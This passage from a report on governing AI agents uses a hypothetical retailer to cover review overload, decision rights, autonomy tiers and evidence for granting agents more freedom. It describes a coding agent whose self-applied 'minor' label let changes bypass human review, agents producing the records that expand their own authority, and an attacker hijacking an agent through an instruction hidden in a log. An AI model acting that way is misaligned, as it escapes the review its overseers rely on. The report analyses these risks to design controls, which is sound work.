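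- It can count incidents and customers' losses in total, as well as per change.
- It can time developers who have to modify older code, since code that nobody understands takes longer to change safely.
- It can pick merged changes at random and have an experienced developer examine them in depth without knowing who or what wrote them. This can find faults that have not yet caused a visible failure.

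### Code that becomes harder to change

Researchers can also track deterioration with programs that analyse code without running it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used such programs on 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and on 1,380 similar projects that did not. They identified adopters by the configuration files that Cursor users leave in a project and followed both groups from January 2024 to August 2025.

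Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The quality problems lasted longer. Warnings about possible faults rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42%. Most of the increase in warnings came from the growth in code, according to a further analysis. Complexity was still about 9% higher after the researchers accounted for size and pace of work, so code written with Cursor also seems to have been somewhat more convoluted.

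More warnings and complexity also predicted slower work later, as Cunningham's debt metaphor suggests. But complexity would have had to triple to cancel Cursor's speed advantage, and it rose by far less. The researchers think many developers probably became frustrated and stopped using the tool, but they could not observe how much anyone used it. The median project had only three contributors, so a company with compulsory reviews might fare better. The tools have also improved since. Automated warnings include false alarms, and a complexity measure designed for human code may be a poor guide to code that mostly agents will maintain.

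However, a controlled experiment by Borg and others, cited in He and colleagues' company study, found no loss of maintainability when developers took over code that someone else had written with AI help. The company study's literature review also cites Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, as evidence that agent-written code churns more, meaning that developers later rewrite or delete more of it. These findings can all be true, because an experiment tests whether a person can work with a manageable amount of AI-assisted code, whereas developers on a live project also have to cope with the volume.

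Surveys give a mixed picture too. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. DORA is Google's research programme on software delivery. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), people who used AI more reported better code but also more instability, DORA's term for releases that fail or need unplanned repairs. AI use had been associated with slower delivery a year earlier and was now associated with faster delivery, but it was still associated with more instability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weak testing and slow feedback, which a larger volume of changes exposes. The survey can't establish that explanation, because it relies on people's own reports and the heaviest users of AI may differ from others in many ways.

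According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), DORA's newest report, a 2026 study of the financial return on AI, warns of an early dip in productivity as teams learn the tools and spend more time checking generated code, and as testing and approval lag behind.

### When reviewers run out of hours

Suppose the retailer's developers and its coding agent produce 40 changes a day, and a colleague needs 30 minutes to review each one. The reviews take 20 hours a day, or one hour each for 20 developers. If AI doubles the changes to 80 a day, full reviews would take 40 hours.

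If the developers still have only 20 hours for review, they can cut each review to 15 minutes or keep it at 30 and let 40 changes a day join a backlog. After four working weeks, the backlog would hold 800 changes, and a new change would wait another 20 working days. Few businesses would tolerate that for long, so the retailer would be under pressure to shorten reviews or drop the rule that every change needs one. It could also have each developer review for two hours a day, using time that AI saves on writing code, but it would then lose some of the extra output it bought the agent for.

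The calculation makes the favourable assumption that changes stay the same size. If they grew as much as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied, and reading time grew in proportion, reading the 80 changes would take about 70 hours.

That company had 3.1 times as many changes but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. People still did more reviewing in total. By rough arithmetic, the number of changes with a reviewer's comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

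Other data show that light review is more widespread, though AI is not clearly the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations with AI projects. In a typical quarter, the share of changes reviewed by people was about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The gap vanishes when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those without any trace of AI. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged changes made by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Many such projects are tiny, and some may have no one else available to review changes.

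The evidence on waiting times conflicts. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes merge faster on average than people's. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for their size, whereas a simple average can make agents look faster if they receive easier tasks. A team can also merge faster by reading less of each change, so faster merging isn't necessarily an improvement.

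### Whether automated review helps

An obvious response is to have AI review the code as well. If an automated reviewer could safely clear half of the retailer's 80 changes, people would again have 30 minutes for each of the other 40. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of changes covered by automated reviews rose from 19% to 84% over the study period, and late in that period the company began approving some changes automatically.

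This relieved the backlog, but mostly because fewer changes went through careful human review. Among changes that received a reviewer's comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026. Changes that skipped such review lowered the overall times.

We don't know whether the automated reviewers caught the faults that people would have caught. The flat revert rate suggests that they did not let through many obvious failures, but the company had no comparison group without them, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. An automated reviewer may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, particularly if it relies on the same model. False alarms also take up human time. Two per change, at three minutes each, would take eight of the retailer's 20 reviewer-hours.

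The retailer could test a reviewer by planting known faults in a copy of its software, including a missing double-refund check, and counting how many the reviewer finds. Review is also meant to ensure that a second person understands the code, which this test would not measure. When an automated reviewer approves an agent's work, the company may have working software that none of its employees can explain.

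### From code quality to safety

None of these studies measured safety directly, and ordinary quality measures can improve while safety gets worse. Removing the retailer's double-refund check made its code shorter and simpler, so a complexity score might well have improved. Safety often depends on a few rare, serious faults, which have little effect on an average over thousands of changes.

The mechanism probably applies to other fields better than the numbers do. Wherever AI increases output faster than people can check it, an organisation has to check less thoroughly, wait longer or find another way to check. However, Demirer and colleagues warn against applying their estimates outside software, since it is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. They cite one parallel from publishing, where Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022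 and 2025 while average quality declined. But those books came from people using AI to write, not from agents acting on a company's behalf.

Failures are also harder to count outside software. For the refund agent, the closest equivalent to a revert is a refund corrected after a complaint. Customers will complain if the agent wrongly refuses them but mostly won't if it overpays them, so a low complaint rate would be weak evidence that overpayments are rare. Checking 100 randomly chosen refunds a month would take about five hours at three minutes each. If 5% of all refunds were wrong, the sample would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one.

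## Who should hold which decision?

When the retailer's team lead let the coding agent's minor changes skip review, she probably thought she was managing her team's queue. She also gave the agent a way to reach live systems without a second person's review, and accepted a gap in the protection against double refunds. She knew how long the queue was but not what a bad change could cost the finance team, and nobody asked them.

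### Eight decisions

Approving an agent involves at least eight decisions, which require different knowledge and often different people. Companies often treat them as a single decision.

- Allowing a use means deciding that an agent may do a kind of work at all, such as issuing refunds. The decider has to know what the company promises its customers and how large a loss it could bear, and should gain little personally from the launch.
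- Setting an agent's permissions means choosing which tools and data it can reach, and up to what amount. This takes detailed knowledge of the job. Staff complain at once when access is too narrow, but nobody complains when it is too wide, so the decider should answer for losses as well as delays.
- Releasing a change puts new code, new instructions or a new model into use. The decider must have read the change and know what depends on it, and should not be its author.
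- Approving a single action, such as one refund above the cap, requires the facts of the case and time to look at them. An employee whose bonus depends on closing cases has a reason to say yes.
- Granting an exception suspends a rule for a time or for a class of cases. The decider has to know why the rule exists, and should not be the person whose work the exception makes easier.
- Accepting a known gap means running the agent without a safeguard that a safety claim requires. The decider needs the debt card, a budget that could absorb the exposure, and a reason to care about customers who would share the loss.
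- Stopping an agent requires only a sign of serious harm. Whoever sees the sign first should be able to act on it without fearing blame for a false alarm.
- Restarting an agent requires knowing what went wrong and whether the repair works. A manager whose department falls further behind every hour is badly placed to judge that.

Exceptions and accepted gaps are easy to confuse. An exception switches off a safeguard the company has, whereas accepting a gap means carrying on although a safeguard is missing. An exception usually opens a gap, so whoever requests an exception should also fill in a debt card.

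### One owner, and exceptions that end

Each agent needs one named owner, who answers for its results and notices when one of these decisions is due. The owner does not have to make all eight.

When a group owns a decision, each member can deny responsibility for it. After a series of scandals at British banks, a parliamentary commission found that senior executives who could not claim ignorance said instead that everyone had been party to a decision, so nobody was to blame. The commission called this "the Murder on the Orient Express defence" (quoted in New Statesman's *Five questions answered*, 2013). It wanted banks to assign key responsibilities to individuals who had formally accepted them, which the UK Government's *Government response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* lists among the proposals needing legislation. The commission also wanted anyone giving up such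 a responsibility to write a handover certificate explaining how they had exercised it and what their successor should know. The retailer's next team lead would learn from a single page of this kind why the reviews had been waived.

Subbarayalu recommends two named owners for each agent, one from the business side and one technical. That makes some sense, because the head of customer service can't read code and an engineer doesn't set refund policy. But each may assume the other is monitoring the agent. The retailer can avoid this by making the head of customer service the sole owner and having a named engineer answer to her for the technical work.

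Nobody should approve their own exceptions or changes. Auditors call this separation of duties, and many regulators require it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends meeting the requirement through review by a colleague, recorded in the software the team already uses. If a developer asks a coding agent for a change and then approves what it wrote, the record contains two names, but one person has controlled the whole change. The reviewer should therefore be someone who did not set the task. Approval by a second agent doesn't separate the duties either if the same developer configured both agents.

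Exceptions should also expire unless someone renews them. At 50 minor changes a month, the team lead's waiver let about 300 unread changes through in six months. A four-week waiver would have let through fewer than 50, and the release system could then have required reviews again automatically.

### Formal and real authority

Someone can hold a decision right without deciding anything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's economic model, a subordinate looks for a project and a superior has the right to choose one. Both must make an effort to learn what the possible projects are worth, and either may fail.

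A superior who knows the projects picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. She accepts it, because some of the other projects are bad enough to make a blind choice worse, and doing nothing would earn her nothing. If neither knows, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, the superior can expect

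EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose the superior is a committee with time to understand one proposal in ten, while the team understands nine in ten. Let B be 100 and α be 0.6. The committee makes its own choice in 10% of cases and approves the team's choice in 81%. In the other 9%, nobody has anything to propose. The committee's expected payoff is 58.6 out of a possible 100. The minutes would record every decision as the committee's, although the team made about eight in nine of them.

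Overload is one cause of this, and urgency is another, since a superior in a hurry investigates less. Adding members to a committee may not help. If seven people share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to read the papers. In some versions of the model, though, the extra readers outweigh that effect.

In the model, a team may also withhold information the committee needs, because a better-informed committee is more likely to overrule it. If the committee's preferred project would give the team only half the benefit of the team's own, a team that usually knows what it wants does better by keeping quiet. Requiring more approvals can therefore leave the committee less well informed.

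Aghion and Tirole offer a theory without measurements, and one of its assumptions is doubtful for safety decisions. In their model, it makes sense for a superior to approve an unread proposal because such proposals bring the superior at least some benefit on average. Suppose that 99 proposals in 100 each gain the committee 60 and the other loses it 10,000. Approving them all unread would lose about 41 per proposal, so the committee should refuse any proposal it doesn't have time to understand.

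Financial firms provide some evidence that committees rubber-stamp changes. *Implementing technology change*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, covers more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to live systems in 2019. Many of the firms had a change advisory board, a committee that approves or rejects changes before release. These boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Major changes were still twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident.

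A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, because teams may hold back proposals that they expect it to reject. Aghion and Tirole raise the same problem with counting how often superiors overrule people. Major changes are also more complex, so they might have caused even more incidents without a board. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports the FCA's suggestion that the boards may work more like flight control, which would mean coordinating changes rather than judging whether they are safe.

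An AI agent can gain real authority in the same way. The retailer's coding agent had no right to waive a review, but the release system relied only on the agent's "minor" label.

A company can respond by getting better information to the person who decides or by moving the decision right to those who have the information. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior does better to delegate decisions that matter relatively little to her, that she can trust the subordinate to make, or that she has little experience with. They also describe a middle option, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in later, though doing so has drawbacks. This option suits €40 refunds. The owner can't easily recover a payment, but she can check a sample of refunds and stop the agent before it repeats a mistake.

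### The three lines model

Many companies already use the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk. Operating teams deliver the product and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff advise the teams, monitor them and challenge their judgement. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board of directors.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 revision, *The Three Lines Model*, treats the lines as roles rather than departments. One person may combine operating and risk roles, but auditors must remain independent of management. Operating teams stay responsible for risk even if the company has a large risk department. Risk staff who set limits or policies have taken on a management role, so someone else must check those limits.

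Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies the model to AI laboratories and large technology companies. He gives the lowest level of operating responsibility to the person who leads each product or research project, and the highest to an executive such as the chief technology officer. He advises against splitting the top level between executives because that can dilute responsibility. He gives the supporting role to risk, legal and compliance teams, and generally not to technical safety or ethics teams, since they rarely see risk management as their job. Internal auditors at large technology companies often neglected AI's effects on society, and the laboratories usually had no internal auditors. In 2022 he found no public sign that either had adopted the model.

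The main criticism relevant here is that the model spreads responsibility so widely that it disappears. Schuett quotes earlier researchers: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Operating teams may count on the risk department to catch their mistakes, while the risk department sees only what those teams choose to show it. Interviews in the magazine Enterprise Risk (2020) also describe a gap in knowledge between the two. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, lists disputed accountabilities and excessive duplication among the difficulties the model has contributed to.

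Schuett replies that the model can also close gaps, for example when two teams each assume the other is handling a risk. He concedes that there seem to be no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. The evidence he found covers only internal audit and includes a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units at these companies perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, though risk may not actually have fallen.

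Companies also get conflicting advice about how strictly to separate the roles. The institute's revision lets operating and risk roles blend, but the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors noted that the British parliamentary commission criticised banks for blurring the lines. A small retailer can afford perhaps one risk manager, so it has little choice but to combine them. Independent audit seems to be the part of the model most worth keeping. The rest describes which groups should be involved in managing a risk but not who decides, so a company that adopts the model still has to assign each decision to a person.

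### A central board or teams within limits

An organisation can send every important decision about its agents to a central board. The board's members can compare proposals from different teams, and they don't share the deadline of the team that wants approval.

The alternative is to let product teams decide within limits set by a shared platform, which is software that every agent must go through to reach payments, data or live systems. The platform can refuse a payment above a set cap or a change that no second person has approved. Within those limits, the people who know the product decide without waiting. Risk staff can also run checks on the platform. According to *Unpicking the Three Lines*, by the accountancy body ICAEW, companies now often automate compliance work and run it alongside the operating teams.

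For software releases, the evidence favours letting teams approve their own changes. DORA's 2019 research associated approval by outside boards or senior managers with slower delivery, and found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which can do more damage. The analyst firm Forrester's *The New Change Management* also found no link between sending every change to a board and fewer failures or better availability. But it found a strong link between effective change management in general and availability, so the results don't support releasing changes without control.

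These are correlations, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. DORA's recommendation also depends on colleagues having time to read each other's changes, and they increasingly lack that time where agents write much of the code. The studies concern releases, so they don't test whether teams make good decisions about which uses to allow or which gaps to accept.

Workload is a better guide to dividing those decisions. A board that met for two hours a week would have 36 seconds for each of the retailer's 200 weekly changes, but 20 minutes for each item if it reviewed only six exceptions and gaps. According to DORA, boards also still have a role in coordinating teams and weighing speed against business risk.

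A mistake in a platform's shared limits affects every agent at once, whereas a mistake in one team's settings affects one product. The platform's staff should therefore need approval from someone outside their team to change the shared limits.

### A table for two agents

The retailer makes the head of customer service the owner of the refund agent and the head of software the owner of the coding agent. A platform lead runs the shared platform and reports to the finance director, so that she doesn't have to judge requests from her own manager. The company has one risk manager and hires an outside firm to do its internal audit.

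"Releasing a change" means releasing new instructions or a new model for the refund agent, or code that the coding agent has written. The row on single actions covers only actions that an agent may not take alone.

| Decision | Agent | Proposes | Decides | Can veto | Must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a use | Refund | Head of customer service | Managing director | Risk manager | Finance manager, platform lead |
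| | Coding | Head of software | Managing director | Risk manager | Developers, platform lead |
| Set permissions | Refund | Engineer who maintains the agent | Head of customer service, within platform limits | Finance manager | Platform lead, risk manager |
| | Coding | Team lead | Head of software, within platform limits | Platform lead | Developers, risk manager |
| Release a change | Refund | Engineer who maintains the agent | A second engineer | Head of customer service | Finance manager, warehouse |
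| | Coding | Developer who set the task | Another developer | Owner of any affected system | Engineer on call |
| Approve a single action | Refund | The agent | Service employee on duty | Finance manager | The customer |
| | Coding | The agent | Engineer on call | Platform lead | Developer who set the task |
| Grant an exception | Refund | Head of customer service | Platform lead | Risk manager | Finance manager, auditor |
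| | Coding | Team lead | Platform lead | Risk manager | Head of software, auditor |
| Accept a known gap | Refund | Head of customer service | Finance director, or managing director if exposure exceeds €100,000 a month | Risk manager | Auditor |
| | Coding | Head of software | Finance director, or managing director if exposure exceeds €100,000 a month | Risk manager | Auditor, owners of affected systems |
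| Stop the agent | Refund | Anyone | Any employee who sees serious harm | Nobody | Head of customer service, engineer on call |
| | Coding | Anyone | Any developer, or the engineer on call | Nobody | Head of software |
| Restart the agent | Refund | Head of customer service | Platform lead | Risk manager | Finance manager, service staff |
| | Coding | Head of software | Platform lead | Risk manager | Developers |

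The auditor has no vote or veto, because with either she could not judge those decisions independently. If the platform lead wants an exception for her own team, the managing director decides. For exceptions and gaps, an unanswered request counts as refused, because these proposals are the most likely to hide a large loss.

### Where the table helps and where it fails

In November the backlog returns, and the team lead wants minor changes to skip review until Christmas. She argues that her team has the right to release its own changes. The head of software agrees, but the platform lead objects.

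The table shows whose decision this is. A change can normally be released only after another developer has read it. Skipping review for changes that nobody has written yet is an exception, so the team lead may propose it and the platform lead decides. She allows it for four weeks, but only for changes to text and images, and the release system checks which files have changed instead of relying on the agent's label. A change that removed the double-refund check would still go to a reviewer. This settles the argument in an afternoon, although the platform lead could still be wrong about which files are harmless.

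In January the warehouse manager connects his courier-claims program to the refund agent's records, and every refund labelled "damaged in transit" now triggers a compensation claim against the courier. About 800 refunds a month have that label, so the retailer is soon claiming €32,000 a month. Most of the claims have no photographs, because the agent still doesn't ask customers for them, and the courier threatens to end its contract.

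Everyone has followed the table. The refund agent has the same permissions as before, nobody has released a change to it, and the warehouse manager was entitled to alter his own software. The head of customer service owns the agent but did not know that its labels now start legal claims. Subbarayalu calls this kind of unapproved widening "authority drift".

The retailer can add a rule that connecting any program to an agent's inputs or outputs counts as a change to its permissions, and the platform can block connections that the owner hasn't approved. These controls would have stopped the warehouse manager's program, but they wouldn't stop an employee from copying the labels into a spreadsheet every Friday and filing the claims by hand. Sharma proposes an exercise that might catch such cases: managers must defend one of an agent's high-stakes decisions as if in court, tracing it back to what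 somebody intended. If the retailer picked a courier claim, the managers would trace it to the label and find that nobody had meant the label to serve as evidence.

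## How much freedom should an agent have, and what evidence earns it more?

The head of customer service has to decide how wide to make the refund agent's permissions. Every few months her supplier will probably tell her that the new model is better, so the retailer can trust the agent with more. A better model may well make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't make any single mistake less expensive for the retailer, or easier to find and undo.

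### Capability and permission

Companies separate ability from authority when they employ people. An experienced buyer may know which supplier to choose and still need a second signature on a large contract. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same distinction to agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate each system on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company lets it do. The capability rating sets the highest level of autonomy that reviewers will consider. If reviewers find the risk unacceptable at that level, they assess the next one down. A system whose risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level needs a redesign.

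Two of ExxonMobil's working systems have one level less autonomy than their capability would permit. One finds and repairs gaps in a platform that collects data from drilling sensors. It could plan and carry out whole repairs alone, but a person approves the consequential ones because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The other may only advise the engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. Staff can check the first system's repairs against the actual data and reverse them, but they have no such check on the second system's recommendations, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues give reasons for these decisions but no failure rates, so the cases don't show whether the company chose the right levels.

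They also advise rating the whole system instead of its parts. Each agent in the data system ranks at the third capability level, but together they can find, diagnose and repair a gap, which puts the whole system at the fourth. Similarly, neither the refund agent nor the warehouse's program could have produced the retailer's courier claims alone.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives another reason to be stricter with agents than with equally able employees. Professional responsibility, career prospects and possible penalties restrain employees but not agents, so an agent's permissions have to provide that restraint and should be narrow. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests limits as fine as read-only access to particular rows of a database. When an agent passes part of a task to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions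 that part requires.

### What the published levels measure

Several published schemes number autonomy levels from low to high, and Britain's financial regulator also has an autonomy spectrum. The same number can mean quite different things from one scheme to another. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), whose scale Safin and Balta adapted, rank systems by the role left to the user. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, attaches a test to each level.

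| Scheme | What a level measures | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's role | The user directs each step | The user watches and can shut the agent down |
| Zheng and colleagues | The authority an organisation hands over and answers for | The agent does one bounded task when called | People set policies and the agent decides within them |
| *Soei* | The freedom of a coding agent, and the evidence needed to grant it | The agent suggests code and a person applies it | The agent merges and deploys code within a policy |

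When the retailer's team lead let minor changes skip review, she moved the coding agent to the top of the *Soei* scale for those changes. The retailer had none of the safeguards that *Soei* requires before that step: signed records of where each piece of code came from, a log that others can replay, and automatic withdrawal of the permission if results get worse.

The refund agent is harder to place. Zheng and colleagues' third level covers agents whose actions are reversible, approved by a person or accompanied by some way of limiting the damage. If the €200 cap counts as limiting the damage, the agent belongs there. Otherwise it belongs at the fourth level, alongside far more dangerous systems that also act irreversibly without supervision. The retailer therefore can't decide what the agent may do from its level alone, and has to look at the harm each action could cause.

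### What should set the tier

Five properties of an action matter most.

- Reversibility comes first because it determines whether finding a mistake still helps. A deployer can sometimes improve it. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", in which the agent's action stays a draft until someone or something confirms it. The retailer could hold each refund for 24 hours, so that a mistake found the same day would cost nothing, but every customer would wait a day longer.
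- Reach of harm is how much one wrong action, or a run of them, can affect. The €200 cap limits a single payment but not the number of payments. The agent normally pays about €13,000 a day, so a daily total of €20,000 would leave room for busy days and still stop a runaway.
- Speed of harm decides whether a person can step in. A confused clerk might issue 20 wrong refunds in an hour. An agent might issue hundreds before anyone opens the dashboard, so a limit that acts beforehand is worth more than an alert.
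- Ease of detection differs even between opposite errors in the same task, since customers rarely report an overpayment.
- Who bears the loss matters because a company tends to be more relaxed about other people's money. A loss that falls on outsiders should count for more than the same loss to the retailer.

Adding these up into a score would be a mistake. A €40 refund is hard to reverse, but the amount is too small for that to matter much. Irreversibility is reason enough to refuse an action that deletes every customer's payment history, however well the action does on the other four.

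### Action type against environment

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets permission tiers for agents that manage Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across groups of computers. The tiers are based on the assumption that an attacker may take complete control of the agent, for instance by hiding an instruction in a log it reads, so permission depends on what the action is and where it happens.

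| Type of action | Development (where programmers try things out) | Staging (a rehearsal copy) | Production (the live system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading a log | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Propose, such as drafting a change | Alone | Alone | Alone, and a person reviews the draft |
| Act, such as restarting a program | Alone | Alone, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a program | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

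Podala Narasimha advises offering a "propose" version of every action, so that the agent can do most of the work on a live system while a person still makes the decision. The author reports no measurements and concedes that a policy can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

The retailer can build a similar table for refunds. Its live cases vary more than its computers do, so the last two columns separate ordinary from unusual cases. A case is unusual if, for example, it is the customer's third claim in three months. The shared platform classifies each case from the order records, because an agent that classified its own cases could widen its own permissions, as the coding agent did with its "minor" label.

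| Action | Test copy with invented orders | Live, ordinary case | Live, unusual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order and the policy | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Draft a refund or a reply | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Pay up to €200 to the original card | Alone | Alone, within the daily total | Needs approval |
| Pay more than €200 | Alone | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Send a refund to another account | Alone | Prepare only; an employee phones the customer | Prepare only; an employee phones the customer |
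| Delete an order or payment record | Needs approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Podala Narasimha's table would require approval for every live payment. The retailer makes an exception for small refunds in ordinary cases, and it needs evidence to justify that exception.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose employees at first approve every refund, and the head of customer service wants to know when they can stop. If the agent gets a share p of cases wrong, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

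(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 refunds without an error, the head of customer service can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 10,000 refunds a month, that is at most about ten errors a month on average, costing €400. Checking every refund takes 500 hours a month, so there is a strong case for letting the agent pay small refunds without review.

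However, the calculation depends on proper checks, and 3,000 of them take 150 hours at three minutes each. If the checkers miss half of all errors, the upper bound doubles to 2 in 1,000. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) warn that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. They recommend adding known errors to the queue to test whether they have.

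The cases must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 refunds came in groups of 30 near-identical claims, each group about a single faulty product, and the agent gets either every claim in a group right or every claim wrong. The retailer then has only 100 independent cases, and the upper bound rises to 3%, or €12,000 a month.

Repeated attempts weaken the test too. An agent that averages one error in 1,000 refunds has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without an error. If the retailer gives it a new 3,000-refund test every month and promotes it after the first clean one, the agent has a 46% chance of promotion within a year. The retailer should set the number of attempts in advance, or ask for a longer record after each failure.

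Weber and Taneja, who work for the software company Pheo, propose a promotion rule that applies to each skill separately. The rate of human corrections must be below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the organisation has a reliable automatic quality score, enough of the agent's work must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. Taken literally, the rule could never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate can't fall below zero. Their pilot didn't test promotion or demotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and another AI model scored the answers.

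An organisation can give an agent more freedom without removing people altogether. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. At first, an expert confirmed every dispatch. As accuracy improved, the organisation dropped that step and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. Safin and Balta don't report the error rate at which it made the change, the figure other organisations would most want to know.

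### Where the record stops counting

Suppose the coding agent also wants permission to delete old tables from the live customer database, a monthly job. A wrong deletion would cost the retailer €200,000. The refund agent's 3,000 clean cases are not evidence about this task, and neither are the coding agent's successful edits to the website. After a year without a mistake, the retailer would have only 12 relevant cases. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the error rate. The average loss could therefore be as high as €44,000 per deletion, while each deletion the agent handles would save an engineer perhaps an hour.

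Collecting 3,000 live cases would take 250 years. The retailer should run thousands of deletions on a copy of the database, but that would only reveal mistakes the copy can reproduce. If the finance team's year-end report depends on a deleted table and the copy doesn't include that report, the tests won't show that the deletion breaks it.

Even for refunds, the record describes a particular agent doing a particular job. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list changes that can make an earlier permission out of date. Several would affect the retailer:

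- The supplier replaces the model or someone rewrites the instructions, so the agent may interpret the same message differently.
- The agent gets a new tool, or an existing tool starts doing more than it did.
- The agent begins passing work to another agent that nobody has assessed.
- The task moves into a more consequential stage, such as from drafting refunds to paying them, although the agent itself is unchanged.
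- A safeguard weakens. If the monthly sample lapses, the agent is no longer operating under the conditions that justified its freedom.

A new kind of customer has much the same effect. If the retailer starts selling to businesses, 3,000 refunds to households are weak evidence of how the agent will handle invoices, bulk orders and contracts with their own refund terms. Fraudsters make the 3/n calculation even less reliable, because it assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and fraudsters repeat whatever works.

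For this reason Zhang and Zhang would let good performance widen an agent's authority only up to a ceiling, "a bound that no performance can move". Only a new decision by the person who granted the permission can raise it. They argue that competence doesn't show that an agent can resist manipulation, and that an agent often produces part of the record that would earn it more power. They prove that the ceiling holds if software outside the agent checks every action and judges its effects correctly. They don't measure how often permissions go out of date.

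After every model change, the retailer can run the new model on its 3,000 checked cases without paying anyone and compare the answers. A good result would justify a shorter period of live checks. *Soei* proposes similar replays, with automatic demotion if a model upgrade makes a measure worse. The retailer would still need new checks, concentrated in a short period. At the 100 refunds a month it samples, it would take 30 months to reach 3,000, and the supplier would probably have changed the model again by then.

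### A policy that adjusts authority each time

Promotion moves an agent up a whole tier at once. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes recalculating an AI system's authority at every decision. The example is investment. An AI system recommends one portfolio, an independently validated process recommends another, and the firm buys a mixture:

executed portfolio = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

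The weight α runs from 0, where the firm ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. Dixon assumes the market is in one of several conditions that nobody can observe directly. In a simple version with two conditions, "calm" and "crisis", each round works as follows.

1. The AI system reads prices and news. It outputs a probability for each condition, a recommended portfolio and a figure for its own confidence.
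2. The policy updates its previous belief for the passage of time. If it put the chance of a crisis at 12.5% yesterday, and the market switches condition one day in ten, it now expects 20%.
3. It combines this with the AI's probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying the two figures for each condition and rescaling them to add up to 100%. If the AI puts the chance of a crisis at 70%, the new belief is 37%.
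4. It calculates "Belief-at-Risk", which is uncertainty × (1 + the shift in belief since the last round) × expected loss. If a crisis would cost 10%, the figure rises from about 0.7 on a settled day to about 4.2.
5. It scores each permitted value of α. The score is the expected return minus penalties for financial risk, for relying on the AI when Belief-at-Risk is high, for departing from the reference and for the cost of intervening. It also allows for effects on later rounds.
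6. It picks the α with the best score, executes the mixture and stores the result for the next round.

Dixon first tested the policy in simulated markets against five simpler rules. It outscored all five when the AI was unstable, improving or good, but one of them narrowly beat it when the AI was always poor. However, the scoring penalised much the same things the policy is designed to avoid. On return relative to risk, the policy's average rank was the same as that of a plain confidence threshold.

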